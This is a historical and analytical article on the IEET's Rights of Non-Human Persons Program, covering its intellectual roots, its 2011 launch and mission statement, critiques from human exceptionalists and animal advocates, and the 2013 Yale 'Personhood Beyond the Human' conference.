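# History of the IEET's Rights of Non-Human Persons Program

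## The institute and the idea of non-human persons before 2011

The Rights of Non-Human Persons Program was an advocacy program of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a small American think tank with roots in the transhumanist movement. The institute announced the program on 11 February 2011 and put George Dvorsky, a Canadian futurist and bioethicist, in charge. The program argued that great apes, cetaceans (whales and dolphins), elephants and parrots are persons, and that the law should protect them about as strongly as it protects people. It was most visible at a Yale conference in 2013, and its public activity later stopped.

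Most of the program's ideas predated it. Some came from transhumanists who wanted to base rights on a being's mind, and others from animal advocates who had been arguing for rights for apes, and later dolphins, since the early 1990s.

### The institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes founded the IEET as a US nonprofit in 2004. The IEET's *2022 Progress Report & 2023 Plans* (2022) calls the institute's outlook "technoprogressive", meaning that it welcomes new technology so long as the technology is safe and fairly shared. This outlook falls between those of two opponents, technology enthusiasts who want no regulation and a "bioconservative" coalition that wants to forbid human enhancement. The institute counts religious conservatives, some environmentalists and left-wing critics of biotechnology as part of that coalition.

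The IEET was part of the wider transhumanist movement. Hughes, quoted by Ronald Bailey in *Reason*, defined transhumanism as the idea that people can use reason to "transcend the limitation of the human condition". The movement had libertarian and progressive wings, and Hughes belonged to the progressive one. He also ran the World Transhumanist Association, the movement's activist body. The IEET was more academic and worked mainly through fellows who wrote articles, op-eds and book chapters. Not all of the fellows called themselves transhumanists.

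In 2006 the institute started four lines of work. Three concerned threats to civilization, longer lives, and images of the posthuman future. The fourth was Rights of the Person, a campaign to "deepen and broaden" the concept of human rights. In February 2011 the institute announced its new program for animals as part of this campaign, which Kristi Scott managed at the time.

### Human, person, legal person

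"Human" is a biological term for a member of *Homo sapiens*. A person in the moral sense is a being of any species whose capacities, above all self-awareness, give it a strong claim to life and liberty. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights, as opposed to a thing someone can own.

People rarely distinguish these in ordinary speech because a typical adult is all three. Other entities may be only one or two. A company can own property and sue, so it is a legal person, but it isn't human and has no inner life. A dolphin isn't human, and the law treats it as a thing, yet several philosophers hold that it is a person in the moral sense. A newborn baby is human and has legal rights from birth, but it cannot reason or reflect on itself, so it fails most tests of personhood based on capacities.

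Infants are a difficult case for anyone who argues from capacities to rights. Lena Groeger, in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Persons of the Sea?* (2010), warned that defining "person" by a checklist makes it hard to justify what we owe to infants and to people with severe mental disabilities. Marco Azevedo, a Brazilian academic, replied beneath the post that a person is a being that can bear duties, and that a baby counts because it belongs to a kind whose members typically can. Dolphins don't belong to such a kind, so he concluded that they are not persons, though persons may still owe them respect. His definition includes babies but makes personhood depend on species again, and another commenter replied that some humans never develop the capacity or later lose it.

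A simpler reply is to treat the capacities as sufficient for rights but not necessary. Dolphins could then gain rights without babies losing any. Hughes did not adopt this reply.

### White's dolphins

The checklist Groeger had in mind was the work of Thomas White, a philosopher who held a chair in business ethics at Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles. In a chapter of his 2007 book *In Defense of Dolphins*, reprinted online as *Are Dolphins 'Persons'?*, White gives eight criteria for being a person:

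1. life;
2. awareness of the surrounding world;
3. the capacity for pleasure and pain;
4. emotions;
5. self-awareness;
6. control over one's own actions;
7. the ability to tell who else is a person, and fitting conduct toward them;
8. advanced thinking, which takes in analysis, memory, the solving of hard problems and communication that gives evidence of thought.

White discusses the first three criteria only briefly, since many animals would meet them. As evidence that dolphins have emotions, he cites the limbic system in their brains, their despondency after a calf dies, and trainers' reports that individuals differ in patience, timidity and playfulness.

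The case that dolphins have a sense of self rests partly on their ability to recognize their own reflections, which few other animals can do. They may also have "signature whistles" that work something like names. In problem-solving research by John Gory and Stan Kuczaj, dolphins devised a new solution before carrying it out. White thinks they could hardly do this without reflecting on the contents of their own minds.

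White draws on observations of wild dolphins to discuss self-control and the treatment of other persons. Since about 1980, a community of Atlantic spotted dolphins in the Bahamas has sought out human swimmers, who give them neither food nor protection. White joined these encounters as a volunteer. During one encounter, a swimmer distracted a calf whose mother was teaching it to fish. The mother ignored the swimmer and slapped her tail in front of Denise Herzing, the scientist who led the group. White interprets this as the dolphin holding Herzing responsible for her group. He also cites old stories of dolphins rescuing sailors, and one from a 1998 regatta in which dolphins led a boat to a man overboard.

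For the last criterion, he cites the dolphin's large cerebral cortex and Lou Herman's experiments, in which two dolphins handled the vocabulary, grammar and syntax of artificial languages.

This evidence is uneven. It is best for the fifth and eighth criteria, where experimenters could control the conditions, and weakest for the seventh, which leans on anecdotes. Swimmers whom dolphins failed to help leave no stories. When White published a shorter version, *Dolphin people* (2010), a reader objected that dolphins also push people out to sea, attack porpoises and corral females by force. (Humans do comparable things and remain persons, so the objection may prove less than it seems to.)

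The list also sets no threshold for personhood. A *Times Higher Education* reviewer of *In Defense of Dolphins* asked whether we should be "quite" nice to species such as dogs, which might meet some of the criteria but not others. A later paper, *Odontocetes ('Toothed Whales')*, applied three other theories of personhood to bottlenose dolphins, orcas and belugas and found "at least borderline personhood". White was less guarded, concluding that dolphins seem to have all the traits philosophers traditionally require. He reasoned that a dolphin is therefore a "who" and cannot be property, and that captivity, drive hunts and fishing methods that accidentally kill dolphins are therefore indefensible.

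### Why transhumanists cared

White was writing about dolphins, but Hughes had reached the same distinction between humans and persons by asking what human rights are based on. In *Saving Human Rights from the Human Racists*, which the IEET posted in March 2006 and which he seems to have written in 2003, Hughes considers three possible foundations. He rejects natural law because people find different truths self-evident; the men who first proclaimed such rights thought it obvious that only white men were fit for full citizenship. He rejects convention as arbitrary, since a society could vote to give grumpy children a right to chocolate ice cream. He settles on the view he finds in John Locke and John Stuart Mill, that rights exist to reduce the suffering of minds and help them reach their potential.

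If so, species is irrelevant. Hughes therefore accepts that some non-humans are persons and that some humans, including fetuses and the brain-dead, are not. He uses the term "human-racism" for the opposing view that human beings have a unique moral worth simply because they are human. That view is more commonly called human exceptionalism.

Whether rights depend on species or on capacities matters a great deal to transhumanists. If rights belong to *Homo sapiens*, people who one day alter their genes or wire computers into their brains might change enough to lose them. Animals with engineered intelligence and thinking machines would also be excluded. Hughes believed that his opponents would regard all of these as "rights-less abominations". If rights depend on capacities, all of them are covered. Hughes named the campaign for ape rights as an important ally because an ape with legal rights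 would be the first breach in the species barrier. In *Humanism for Personhood* (2004), he asked for citizenship for all persons, "ape, human, posthuman or machine".

Hughes's book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) turned this into a political program in which personhood would replace humanity as the basis of democratic citizenship. Charles Rubin, reviewing it in *The New Atlantis* in 2006, called personhood a concept "whose vagueness [Hughes] acknowledges". Rubin made the remark in passing, but it deserves more weight. Officials can check whether someone was born to human parents, but there is no agreed test for how much self-awareness makes a citizen. The program would need such a test because self-awareness comes in degrees and citizenship does not.

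Dvorsky's contribution was about animals from the start. In May 2006 he spoke at an IEET conference on enhancement and human rights at Stanford Law School, where he argued for "uplift", the use of technology to raise the intelligence of other animals. The institute published his paper as a monograph. *All Together Now* (2006) argues that once humans know how to uplift apes, dolphins and elephants, they will have a duty to do so.

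Dvorsky builds the argument on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing their own place in it. Rawls thought they would be cautious and choose rules that made the worst-off as well off as possible. Dvorsky says the veil should hide one's species too. A chooser who might turn out to be a chimpanzee in a technologically advanced human society would want chimpanzees to have access to enhancement. He therefore counts uplift as a "primary good", Rawls's term for the things anyone needs whatever their aims in life, and considers withholding it unjust. Apes can't consent to uplift, so Dvorsky infers their consent from what they would choose as free and rational agents behind the veil.

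This argument is flawed because the chooser already has the kind of mind that uplift would produce, and may well prefer it for that reason. Dvorsky's practical suggestion, to uplift a few animals and ask them what they think, has the same flaw. He considers a related objection, that justice should let animals be happy as animals. He answers that once the technology exists, an unequal share of it keeps them from a just life, but this assumes that they need the technology.

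In the paper, Dvorsky proposed legal personhood as a safeguard. He feared that engineers would breed "happy slaves", animals that could do dangerous or degrading work without minding it, and he thought legal rights were the surest way to prevent this. He replied to human exceptionalists, such as the ethicist Wesley Smith, that species is a useful idea in genetics but a poor measure of moral worth. But he also wrote that great apes "can be construed as disabled humans", which judges apes by human abilities. He was still defending uplift three years later, writing "The more the merrier, I say" in *What is "Uplift?"* (2009).

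### Apes, dolphins and the law

Hughes wanted as an ally the Great Ape Project, which the philosophers Peter Singer and Paola Cavalieri founded in 1993. It sought the rights to life, liberty and freedom from torture for chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. In a letter that Kenan Malik published in *human rights and animal rights*, Singer noted that the principle behind his book *Animal Liberation* covers every being with interests, but that he was prepared to restrict the campaign to apes.

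In 2006, the legal scholar Gary Francione criticized the project for ranking animals by their likeness to humans. He argued that personhood requires only sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The IEET never fully settled whether sentience is enough. Its 2011 program named only a few intelligent species, but its 2022 report favors definitions of personhood that "take in all sentient beings", which would include chickens.

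New Zealand passed a law in 1999 that required government approval for research on great apes. On 25 June 2008 a Spanish parliamentary committee declared its support for the Great Ape Project, a vote that a Project Syndicate commentary, *the rights of apes and humans* (2008), called historic. The declaration did not make any ape a legal person. Dvorsky had written in 2006 that other countries would probably follow Spain and New Zealand.

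The American lawyer Steven Wise planned to persuade state judges to recognize particular animals as legal persons under the common law. In 2007 he began what became the Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP), at first as a project of the Center for the Expansion of Fundamental Rights. He spent years on research before filing the first suits in December 2013.

At its February 2010 meeting in San Diego, the American Association for the Advancement of Science held a panel on dolphin intelligence with the words "Dolphins as Nonhuman Persons" in its title. White spoke there, and Loyola Marymount University reported his estimate that 300,000 dolphins a year die in tuna fishermen's nets. *Good Morning America* reported that the phrase "non-human persons" had caught on among some scientists.

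In May a group of scholars met at the University of Helsinki for one public day and one closed day. The GAP Project's report, *Cetaceans' Rights Declaration is approved* (2010), lists White, Cavalieri and the cetacean researchers Hal Whitehead and Lori Marino among them. On 22 May they agreed on a declaration of ten articles that would give every cetacean a right to life and free movement. The text on the Cetacean Rights site also rules out ownership of any cetacean by a state, company or individual and protects cetacean "cultures" from disruption. White's evidence concerned dolphins, but the signatories extended personhood to every whale. No such declaration has entered international law, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor.

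The IEET had addressed the subject before either meeting. On 5 January 2010 it published an article by Kyle Munkittrick, who had read in *The Times* of London that scientists were coming to see dolphins as non-human persons. Munkittrick asked what would follow if the law gave dolphins limited rights like those of a human child. He suggested that dolphins might hold a kind of sovereignty over their waters, perhaps as a United Nations protectorate. Zoos and aquariums would have to give them up, because keeping them would amount to imprisonment. Public funding for dolphin research would rise sharply, since lawmakers would need to know what kind of minds dolphins have. Killing a dolphin would be murder, and deaths from fishing would count as genocide.

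Munkittrick's conclusion about aquariums follows fairly easily from his premise, but the others are less well supported. Children do not hold territory, an accidental killing is not murder, and genocide in law requires an intent to destroy a group. He was more careful about the politics. He thought recognition would be nearly impossible without near-worldwide agreement, and he invited readers to imagine an animal-rights equivalent of COP15, the Copenhagen climate summit that had ended in disappointment a few weeks before.

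## The launch in February 2011 and the first objections

The institute announced the program on 11 February 2011 as an effort to win "human-level rights" for certain other species. Three people explained the reasons in the announcement. Hughes, the executive director, presented the program as a continuation of the institute's work for human rights. He said that ideas about who counts as a person keep changing and that it was time to widen the definition. Dvorsky, who sat on the board and would head the program, said researchers had learned so much about animal minds that "we really have no choice" but to take animal personhood seriously. Kristi Scott, who managed the parent campaign, saw history as the gradual inclusion of people whom society had kept at its margins, and said this trend now "compels us to cross the species barrier".

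Scott's reason is the weakest. The marginalized groups that won rights in the past were human, so a believer in human exceptionalism can support all of those gains and still oppose extending rights to non-humans.

Dvorsky's reason has a gap in it. He said that some animals "meet the criteria of legal personhood", but research alone can't show this, because legal personhood, which companies also have, does not depend on any general test of mental ability. Experiments can show that a dolphin recognizes itself in a mirror. To get from there to legal rights, Dvorsky needed the moral premise that rights should follow capacities, which Hughes had been defending for years. (Confusion about the term has lasted. Fourteen years later, Prall (2025), in *Animal Rights Before Legal Personhood*, was still complaining that people had misunderstood it.)

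### The mission statement

In its mission statement, the institute named great apes, cetaceans, elephants and parrots. It said that these animals show traits consistent with being a person, including self-awareness, intentionality (roughly, acting on purpose), creativity, symbolic communication and "many others", which it didn't list. The four named traits don't include emotions or the capacity for pleasure and pain, which were both among White's eight criteria for dolphins. The institute didn't say whether an animal needs all of the traits, or how much of each, and it cited no study for any of the species.

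The rights it claimed for these animals were more definite. They should live in liberty, free from slavery, torture, experimentation, "undue confinement" and the threat of unnatural death. They should live in their natural habitats or, where that is impossible, have the best possible life in captivity, for example in a sanctuary.

The previous year's Helsinki declaration was stricter, ruling out captivity for cetaceans altogether. The IEET's exception for sanctuaries is sensible, since a chimpanzee that grew up in a laboratory may not survive release. But "undue" and "not possible" are loose terms, and the institute didn't say who would apply them. A zoo could argue that its elephants cannot go back to the wild and that its own enclosure is the best available alternative.

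The program aimed to refine the definition of personhood and the criteria for recognizing it in other species, and to support neuroscience research into the processes that give rise to it. It also aimed to persuade the public that some animals are persons and to supply allied groups with evidence and arguments.

The first aim fits badly with the rest of the statement. The institute was still looking for the criteria of personhood, yet it had already declared it "a moral and legal imperative" to extend human rights to every being with the relevant traits. The last aim was to produce evidence "in favor of" animal personhood. That is normal for a campaign, but someone trying to find out whether parrots are persons would also look for evidence that they are not.

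The aims do not include litigation, or drafting or lobbying for a bill. Hughes promised that the institute would work to see legal personhood for animals "come to fruition", but under this plan other groups would have to bring the lawsuits or bills. Steven Wise was preparing to go to court. In an article for his Nonhuman Rights Project, he examined how to win personhood for an animal in a state high court, and he was teaching animal rights law at four American law schools at the time. Because the two efforts had such similar names, Dvorsky later distinguished them for his readers. In Gizmodo's *When does an animal count as a person*, he introduced Lori Marino as science director of Wise's organization, "not to be confused with" his own program.

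The mission statement also names only animals. Its wording would cover a machine that had the right traits, but artificial intelligence appears nowhere in the announcement.

### Who ran it

Hughes said that the institute was well placed to do this work partly because of its "impressive body of advisors". He named none of them, and he was speaking of the institute as a whole. It is unclear whether the program ever had its own advisers. Two Pearltrees link collections, *Non-human persons* and *Rights of Non-Human Persons*, preserve parts of the program's web page, and no adviser appears in either. The institute's web address for "advisors" leads to IEET's *Board of Directors*, a later page that lists five directors: Dvorsky, Richard Eskow, David Wood, Mark Walker and PJ Manney. Only Dvorsky's entry mentions the program.

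Hughes interviewed White about dolphins in March 2011, six weeks after the launch. In its notes to the recording, the IEET introduced White as a professor, an author and a co-author of the Helsinki declaration. It did not describe him as an adviser or mention any other role in the program.

The announcement calls Dvorsky program director, and he later called himself its "founder and Chair". A biography of him in the first Pearltrees collection describes the program as "a group", which suggests it had other members. The announcement invited readers to join a mailing list and to write to Dvorsky if they wanted to contribute. None of these pages mentions anyone else whose job was to run the program, so much depended on how much time Dvorsky had for it.

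### Smith's criticism

The first prominent critic was Wesley Smith, the human exceptionalist whom Dvorsky had argued against in 2006. Smith, a lawyer, blogged for *First Things*, a conservative religious magazine. A pastor's blog had copied part of his post by 14 February, so he must have responded within three days.

In First Things' *Transhumanists Launch Campaign for Animal Personhood*, Smith argues that the program serves a transhumanist goal of redesigning human beings. He sees the belief that human beings have a special worth as the main philosophical obstacle to that goal. Attacking the belief openly would be difficult, he argues, and it is easier to raise other species to the human level so that this level is no longer special and the "would-be redesigners" have more freedom. Smith doesn't expect the technology to work, but he worries about the "eugenics values" he thinks transhumanists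 are spreading and about what the campaign would do to people's sense of their own worth.

Smith was right about the connection, because Hughes had wanted ape rights to be the first breach in the species barrier. But Smith's claim that transhumanists were acting "by stealth" was wrong, since Hughes had set out the strategy in a published book, which Smith quotes.

His argument also depends on the premise that rights lose value as more beings hold them. Titles of nobility do lose value this way, but it is hard to see why freedom from torture would. If a chimpanzee gains that freedom, nobody else has less of it, though some patients might lose the benefit of an experiment. Dvorsky called the argument "pernicious" when he mentioned it in May, but he didn't say what was wrong with it.

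Smith makes a better argument for his conclusion in *In Defense of Human Exceptionalism*, one that does not depend on rights being scarce. He draws on the philosopher Mortimer Adler. We justify harnessing, eating and exterminating animals by our superiority to them. If we differ from them only in degree, Adler asked, why couldn't "superior" groups of humans treat "inferior" ones the same way? The worry is that a theory that ranks animals by capacity could also be used to rank people, since human capacities vary too.

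How much this damages the program depends on which text one takes as its basis. The mission statement extends rights to more beings without taking them away from anyone. It is compatible with the view that the listed traits are sufficient but not necessary for rights, a position the Nonhuman Rights Project also came to argue in court. Hughes's own theory is more vulnerable because he accepted that some humans are not persons.

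Smith also complained that the new persons would have no responsibilities to go with their rights, and wouldn't even know that their status had changed. A reader made a similar point beneath the IEET's announcement, but noted that the law defines companies as persons without defining their duties very well. Babies have rights and no duties, so the complaint doesn't settle the matter, but judges have taken it seriously. According to a news report in the first Pearltrees collection, a New York appeals court later refused to treat chimpanzees as legal persons because they take no part in the "societal bargains" that guarantee rights. The philosopher Jeff Sebo has since argued that any reasonable basis for personhood, including contracts, admits at least some nonhumans if people apply it consistently.

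Some of the dispute came from the institute's own language. Smith said that it wanted animals to have "rights equal to our own", and the phrase "human-level rights" can be read that way. White was clearer about the limits, explaining in Scientific American's *Nonhuman Personhood Rights (and Wrongs)* that whales and dolphins would not vote, sit on juries or go to public school. Personhood would oblige governments to protect them from slaughter and abuse. The rights in the IEET's mission statement are of this kind too, so the institute's position was closer to White's than to the program Smith described.

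Smith ended with uplift, quoting the passage in *Citizen Cyborg* where Hughes predicts that genetically enhanced chimpanzees will force people to admit that "intelligent personhood" is the ticket to citizenship. Smith replied that if animals must become like us to prove that we are not exceptional, then we are exceptional. This doesn't refute Hughes, who never denied that human abilities are unusual. He denied that belonging to the human species is what matters, and an uplifted chimpanzee still wouldn't belong to it.

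The passage is also awkward for the program because Hughes had written in 2004 that only modified animals would fully challenge "human racism", whereas in 2011 the institute said that bonobos qualified as they were. The mission statement doesn't mention uplift, although Dvorsky had called it a duty. In IEET's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Animal "Uplift"* (2011), three out of four readers with an opinion opposed uplifting other species, even though the website leaned transhumanist. The poll drew about 400 responses from people who chose to answer, so it is weak evidence of wider public opinion.

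Smith's account spread through religious media. Brinkmann, in *Campaign Launched to Promote Animal "Personhood"*, repeated most of it for the Catholic group Women of Grace, including his misnaming of the IEET as the "Institute for Emerging Ethics and Technologies". She also wrongly defined "transhumanists" as people who fight to give animals human rights. Catholic Moral Theology's *The "Real and Present Threat" of Non-Human Personhood?*, a response to a later article by Smith, praises his work on euthanasia but calls his focus on human exceptionalism odd, especially for someone who often takes a Christian approach.

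### Property, hierarchy and experiments

Animal rights advocates objected for different reasons. In May 2011 Dvorsky responded to an article arguing that the program would leave other sentient animals as property, replace the old hierarchy with a new one, and lead to more experiments on animals.

He dealt first, and briefly, with experiments, writing in the IEET post that it "simply does not follow" that animals outside the list would become fair game. This is logically correct, since giving rights to apes removes no protection from monkeys or pigs. However, he offers no evidence on the factual question of whether laboratories that lost their apes would use more monkeys.

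He didn't answer another version of the objection. Karen Davis, an advocate for farmed birds, later argued in *Animal Personhood* that if animals must earn their status, scientists will have to test them. She foresaw "painful, stressful, and demeaning experiments over decades or centuries" to determine whether species qualified. Her argument applies closely to the IEET's program, because the institute wanted both more neuroscience to identify the basis of personhood and freedom from experimentation for persons. A species whose status is still in doubt would not yet have that freedom. Some of the research could be harmless, like much of the research behind White's evidence about dolphins, but the institute didn't require it to be.

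Dvorsky answered the objections about property and hierarchy together. He remarked that the program infuriated both human exceptionalists and "die-hard animal rights advocates", and he defended it as a middle way. He argued that extending rights to animals is a gradual process that "out of necessity" involves a hierarchy. The first step, in his view, was to get people to accept the idea of a non-human person and to win strong protection for a few species. Others would follow, and he did not think that rights would stop at apes, cetaceans and elephants, "or even advanced artificial intelligence".

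Those five words are his only reference to AI in the post. They place it in a series he expected to continue, but he doesn't say what would qualify a machine. He says the listed animals should be protected first because they are more prone to emotional and existential distress. A machine that was self-aware and creative but incapable of distress would satisfy the mission statement, though this reason would not apply to it.

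Dvorsky also told his critics that nearly all of their strategies for winning meaningful legal protection had "utterly and completely failed", and that the IEET's approach was unique. Both claims are too strong. Most American states had by then made animal cruelty a felony, although such laws still treat animals as property. The Great Ape Project had started with a few species nearly twenty years earlier. Smith described the program's origins more accurately than Dvorsky did when he called it Singer's project "with greater diversity".

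### A pig and a parrot

If the law adopted the mission statement in full, nobody could keep a parrot in a cage for company, sell it or use it in an experiment. A parrot that had hatched in captivity and couldn't live in the wild would go to a sanctuary or something like one. A pig would gain nothing. A farmer could still own it, confine it and send it to slaughter, and a laboratory could still buy it. Dvorsky says only that "ultimately" we must protect every creature that can suffer. He gives no date and doesn't say what the protection would include.

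Dvorsky's reply accepts the hierarchy objection and argues that the hierarchy is worth having. His tactical reason is that campaigners should start where they can win. On this reasoning, pigs would get their rights later, and the hierarchy should disappear as the campaign succeeds. His moral reason is that animals differ in their capacity to suffer and in how sophisticated their minds are, so some deserve special protection. If that is true, it will still be true after apes and dolphins have their rights, and a pig with a simpler mind will always rank below them.

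He also doesn't show that the pig belongs below the parrot. He writes that one can make "a strong case" for the animals on the list, but he doesn't compare them with any animal left off it. The parrot is missing from the list in his May post. Even if this was an oversight, it shows how little determined an animal's place, because without a stated threshold, supporters of the parrot or the pig could appeal only to the list.

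Dvorsky had already asked, in a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Redefining personhood*, whether personhood is a spectrum or a fixed state, and whether all persons should have the same rights wherever they fall on the spectrum. By May 2011 he had decided that it was a spectrum. But the program's rights were all or nothing, so a parrot would get human-equivalent protection and an animal just short of personhood would get none.

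Other writers have tried to avoid that drop. Warren, in *Difficulties with the Strong Animal Rights Position*, holds that all sentient animals have rights, but that most have weaker rights than persons do, which we may override for reasons that would not justify overriding a person's. Kanet, in *Legal Patiency*, proposes something similar in law. American law divides everything into persons and property, and she would add a third category, the "legal patient", for sentient animals that are not persons. The pig would then have some limited rights immediately, whatever use people had for it. This wouldn't satisfy an advocate who rejects all hierarchy, but it would answer much of the complaint about property, and Dvorsky could have adopted it without giving up anything he said about apes.

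Dvorsky's own answer was that more species would follow. He told animal advocates that he expected "entire sets and subsets" of new persons as time passed. Famous Trials' *The Case AGAINST Recognizing Animals as "Persons" for Legal Purposes* includes the objection that no principled line separates the animals that should count as persons from those that should not, and that judges need to draw lines. Dvorsky's answer was unlikely to reassure a judge with that concern.

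## Public work from 2012 to 2014 and the Yale conference

Dvorsky did much of the program's public work as a journalist for io9, a science and science-fiction website whose archive is now on Gizmodo. He interviewed people about animal persons and followed the lawsuits on the animals' behalf. He also wrote the fullest account of the program's largest event, a three-day conference at Yale in December 2013. His account is not neutral, because he was one of the conference's organizers.

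### Marino and Shook

In mid-November 2012 Dvorsky interviewed two academics about what a person is, and Boing Boing (2012) linked to the interview on 16 November. Lori Marino, a neuroscientist at Emory University and the NhRP's science director, wanted legal personhood for great apes, elephants, cetaceans and some birds. John Shook, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, supported animal rights in general but thought personhood was the wrong way to get them.

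Shook told Gizmodo that a checklist for personhood must pick out only those "higher" species that seem sensible while also including every human being, and he thought no list could do both. A list that included comatose humans would also include frogs, and one that included newborn babies would also include gophers. A stricter list would keep out the gophers but would also exclude some humans, which he expected to cause far more controversy than a law against cruelty. He preferred to use new research on sentience to arouse compassion for many species.

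His dilemma is real for anyone who thinks the listed traits are necessary for personhood, not just sufficient. Dvorsky came close to this position in the same article. He recommended the bioethicist Joseph Fletcher's list of fifteen attributes as one of the better attempts at a definition, and acknowledged that a human in a permanent vegetative state would not meet its criteria.

Marino's reply was mostly about whether compassion is enough. She said that animals are legally property and that cruelty laws are "human-oriented", so little of substance would change until animals had a legal status of their own. She also expected a change of status to alter public attitudes, as she believed it had for enslaved Africans. She was right on the narrow legal point, because cruelty laws can punish an owner who beats a chimpanzee but can't free a chimpanzee whose owner obeys them.

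Marino was also willing to accept the result that Shook considered absurd. She thinks that all animals with a central nervous system are conscious, including *Aplysia*, a sea slug, and she personally regards every animal with a brain as a person. The NhRP's list was shorter because it was based on the available scientific evidence. Marino and Shook both cared about far more species than the program named, but they disagreed about whether the word "person" would help those animals.

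In support of Marino, Dvorsky cited the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, which a group of scientists had signed earlier that year. He wrote that it declared many animals conscious "to the degree that humans are". The sentence he quoted says that non-human animals have the brain structures and chemistry that underlie conscious states, along with the capacity for intentional behavior, but it doesn't compare degrees of consciousness.

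### The conference at Yale

The conference, Personhood Beyond the Human, ran from 6 to 8 December 2013. The IEET organized it with three Yale groups: the Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, the Animal Ethics Group and the Technology and Ethics Group. Cook's *Yale to host conference on non-human personhood* also lists the Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) as a sponsor. Dvorsky calls the NhRP an official endorser, and the NhRP names only the IEET and the three Yale groups as organizers. The IEET's staff was small. A photo caption in Dvorsky's report, which the IEET republished from io9, identifies "the IEET team" as Dvorsky, Hughes and Kris Notaro.

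Dvorsky announced the speakers in io9's *Peter Singer and David Brin to speak at animal personhood conference*. He wrote that the program's goal was personhood for dolphins, whales, elephants and all great apes. The list left out parrots, as had his May 2011 reply to critics. He also wrote that India had named dolphins as persons "at least in principle", although he linked to an article whose headline denied that India had given them the status of humans.

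Peter Singer opened the conference on the Friday with a talk that the IEET lists as "Who is a person? A Non-Speciesist Answer". He argued that animals are ends in themselves because their suffering matters. Singer had attracted hostile press months earlier, when The Washington Times (2013) repeated an account by the news site LifeSiteNews of his views on killing disabled newborns.

Steven Wise, the other keynote speaker, spoke in the same week that the NhRP filed its first suits, three petitions in New York state courts on behalf of four chimpanzees. Tommy lived alone in a cage in a shed, Kiko lived alone in Niagara Falls, and the other two had been subjects of research at Stony Brook University on the evolution of walking upright. Wise asked for writs of habeas corpus, which require a jailer to justify holding a prisoner. He did not allege that the owners had broken any welfare law. Habeas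 corpus protects persons, so a judge who used it to free a chimpanzee would be accepting that the chimpanzee was a person.

Judges dismissed all three suits within days. According to Wise, one judge encouraged him to continue, saying, "What a great argument. You lose!"

Wise described two arguments to the Yale audience. The liberty argument was that chimpanzees are autonomous, and that autonomy qualifies a being for the right to bodily liberty. The equality argument was that beings with such capacities should be equal before the law. He asked only for negative rights, meaning rights not to suffer harm or interference. He also denied that rights require duties, since children have many rights "but without the responsibilities".

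Limiting the claim to negative rights made it look modest and addressed the concern that chimpanzees would be given the vote. But a captive chimpanzee can't just be left alone. Someone has to house and feed it for decades, so in practice its liberty would depend on a sanctuary with enough room and money. The IEET's mission statement had allowed for this with its clause on the best possible life in captivity.

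Jonathan Lovvorn, a litigator at the Humane Society of the United States, doubted the strategy for another reason. Davis (2013), in *Personhood Beyond the Human*, quotes him from the press coverage. He found the arguments academically powerful but "just not feasible" in court, because judges might fear that chickens or rats would come next. Davis, who argued in her own talk that chickens should come next, called this defeatist and compared it to doubts about the civil rights movement.

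### What science can prove

Marino spoke after Wise and held up a thick stack of affidavits. In them, scientists described capacities of chimpanzees that the NhRP considered critical for legal personhood, including a sense of self, awareness of others, complex problem solving and "mental time travel", the ability to recall the past and imagine the future. She said the NhRP had no bias toward chimpanzees and had started with the "lowest hanging fruit" because "we've got to go where the evidence is".

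This is a sensible way to choose a test case, but it gives a poor picture of which animals have these capacities. Evidence accumulates for the species scientists study, and they have studied chimpanzees intensively. The program had promised in 2011 to supply allied groups with this kind of evidence. In his report, Dvorsky doesn't credit the institute with any of the evidence, and the NhRP seems to have gathered its own.

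Lori Gruen, a philosopher at Wesleyan University, raised a more basic difficulty. She agreed that fairness requires us to extend concern to others with similar capacities, but said there can't be scientific proof of personhood in great apes because personhood is a normative concept. To call an ape a person is partly to say how others ought to treat it. Researchers can test whether an ape remembers yesterday or feels pain, but they can't test which of these capacities gives it a claim to liberty.

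One of the program's aims was to support neuroscience research into the processes that give rise to personhood, which treated personhood as something that brains produce. If Gruen is right, this put the steps in the wrong order, because which capacities count toward personhood is a philosophical question that has to be answered first. Once those capacities are chosen, the research becomes useful. If the criterion is the capacity to suffer, which Gruen considered more important than any special ability, it matters a great deal which nervous systems can produce suffering.

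This objection is weaker against Marino's affidavits than against the program's research plan. She offered them as evidence of autonomy, and Wise supplied the norm separately by arguing that the common law values autonomy and equality. But the objection does defeat her earlier remark that the NhRP was letting science "lead our legal definition."

Wynn Schwartz, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, tried to derive the norm from ordinary usage. In *Personhood Beyond the Human* (2013), a draft of his talk, he starts with an undisputed case of a person and changes its features one at a time so that people can see where they stop agreeing. The person in this first case acts deliberately, meaning it pursues a goal, knows it is doing so and has chosen to. It acts for four kinds of reason: pleasure, self-interest, beauty or truth, and right and wrong. It also has language, which lets others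 know what it considered and rejected.

Schwartz was sure that his dog Banjo had the first two kinds of reason and unsure about the others. He suspected that cetaceans, elephants, other primates and some parrots might have most of the features, a list very close to the IEET's. Since nobody can prove that something is a person, he proposed treating a being as one if there are any grounds for it, until there is enough reason to stop. The result depends heavily on this policy, which is generous to animals. A judge who worried more than Schwartz did about treating non-persons as persons could accept all of his observations and still not free any animals.

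### A hen in front of a mirror

The conference concentrated on primates, according to Davis, and she used her Sunday talk to speak for chickens. She read the audience a story about Freddaflower, a hen who liked to preen in front of a full-length mirror and seemed to know whom she was looking at. The story is weak evidence of self-recognition, because a hen might preen there for other reasons and Davis was fond of her. It does illustrate a fair point, that scientists have been selective about which animals' minds they test.

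Davis's main objection, which did not depend on the mirror test, was to comparing competent adults of one species with "the incompetent capacities" of another. In the published version, *The Provocative Elitism of “Personhood” for Nonhuman Creatures* (Davis, 2014), she points out that no chimpanzee could survive in a forest with the mind of a toddler. Tests designed around human abilities also favor animals with human-like bodies. Chimpanzees could learn American Sign Language partly because they have hands, and an animal with fins or hooves would fail however clever it was.

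This criticism applies directly to Dvorsky's 2006 remark that great apes "can be construed as disabled humans". It applies less to Wise, who also compared animals with children and severely disabled people. He was comparing their legal position as beings with rights and no duties. Davis calls it "necessary and just" to class animals with vulnerable humans for legal protection, but she objects when people go on to treat the minds of animals and vulnerable humans as equivalent.

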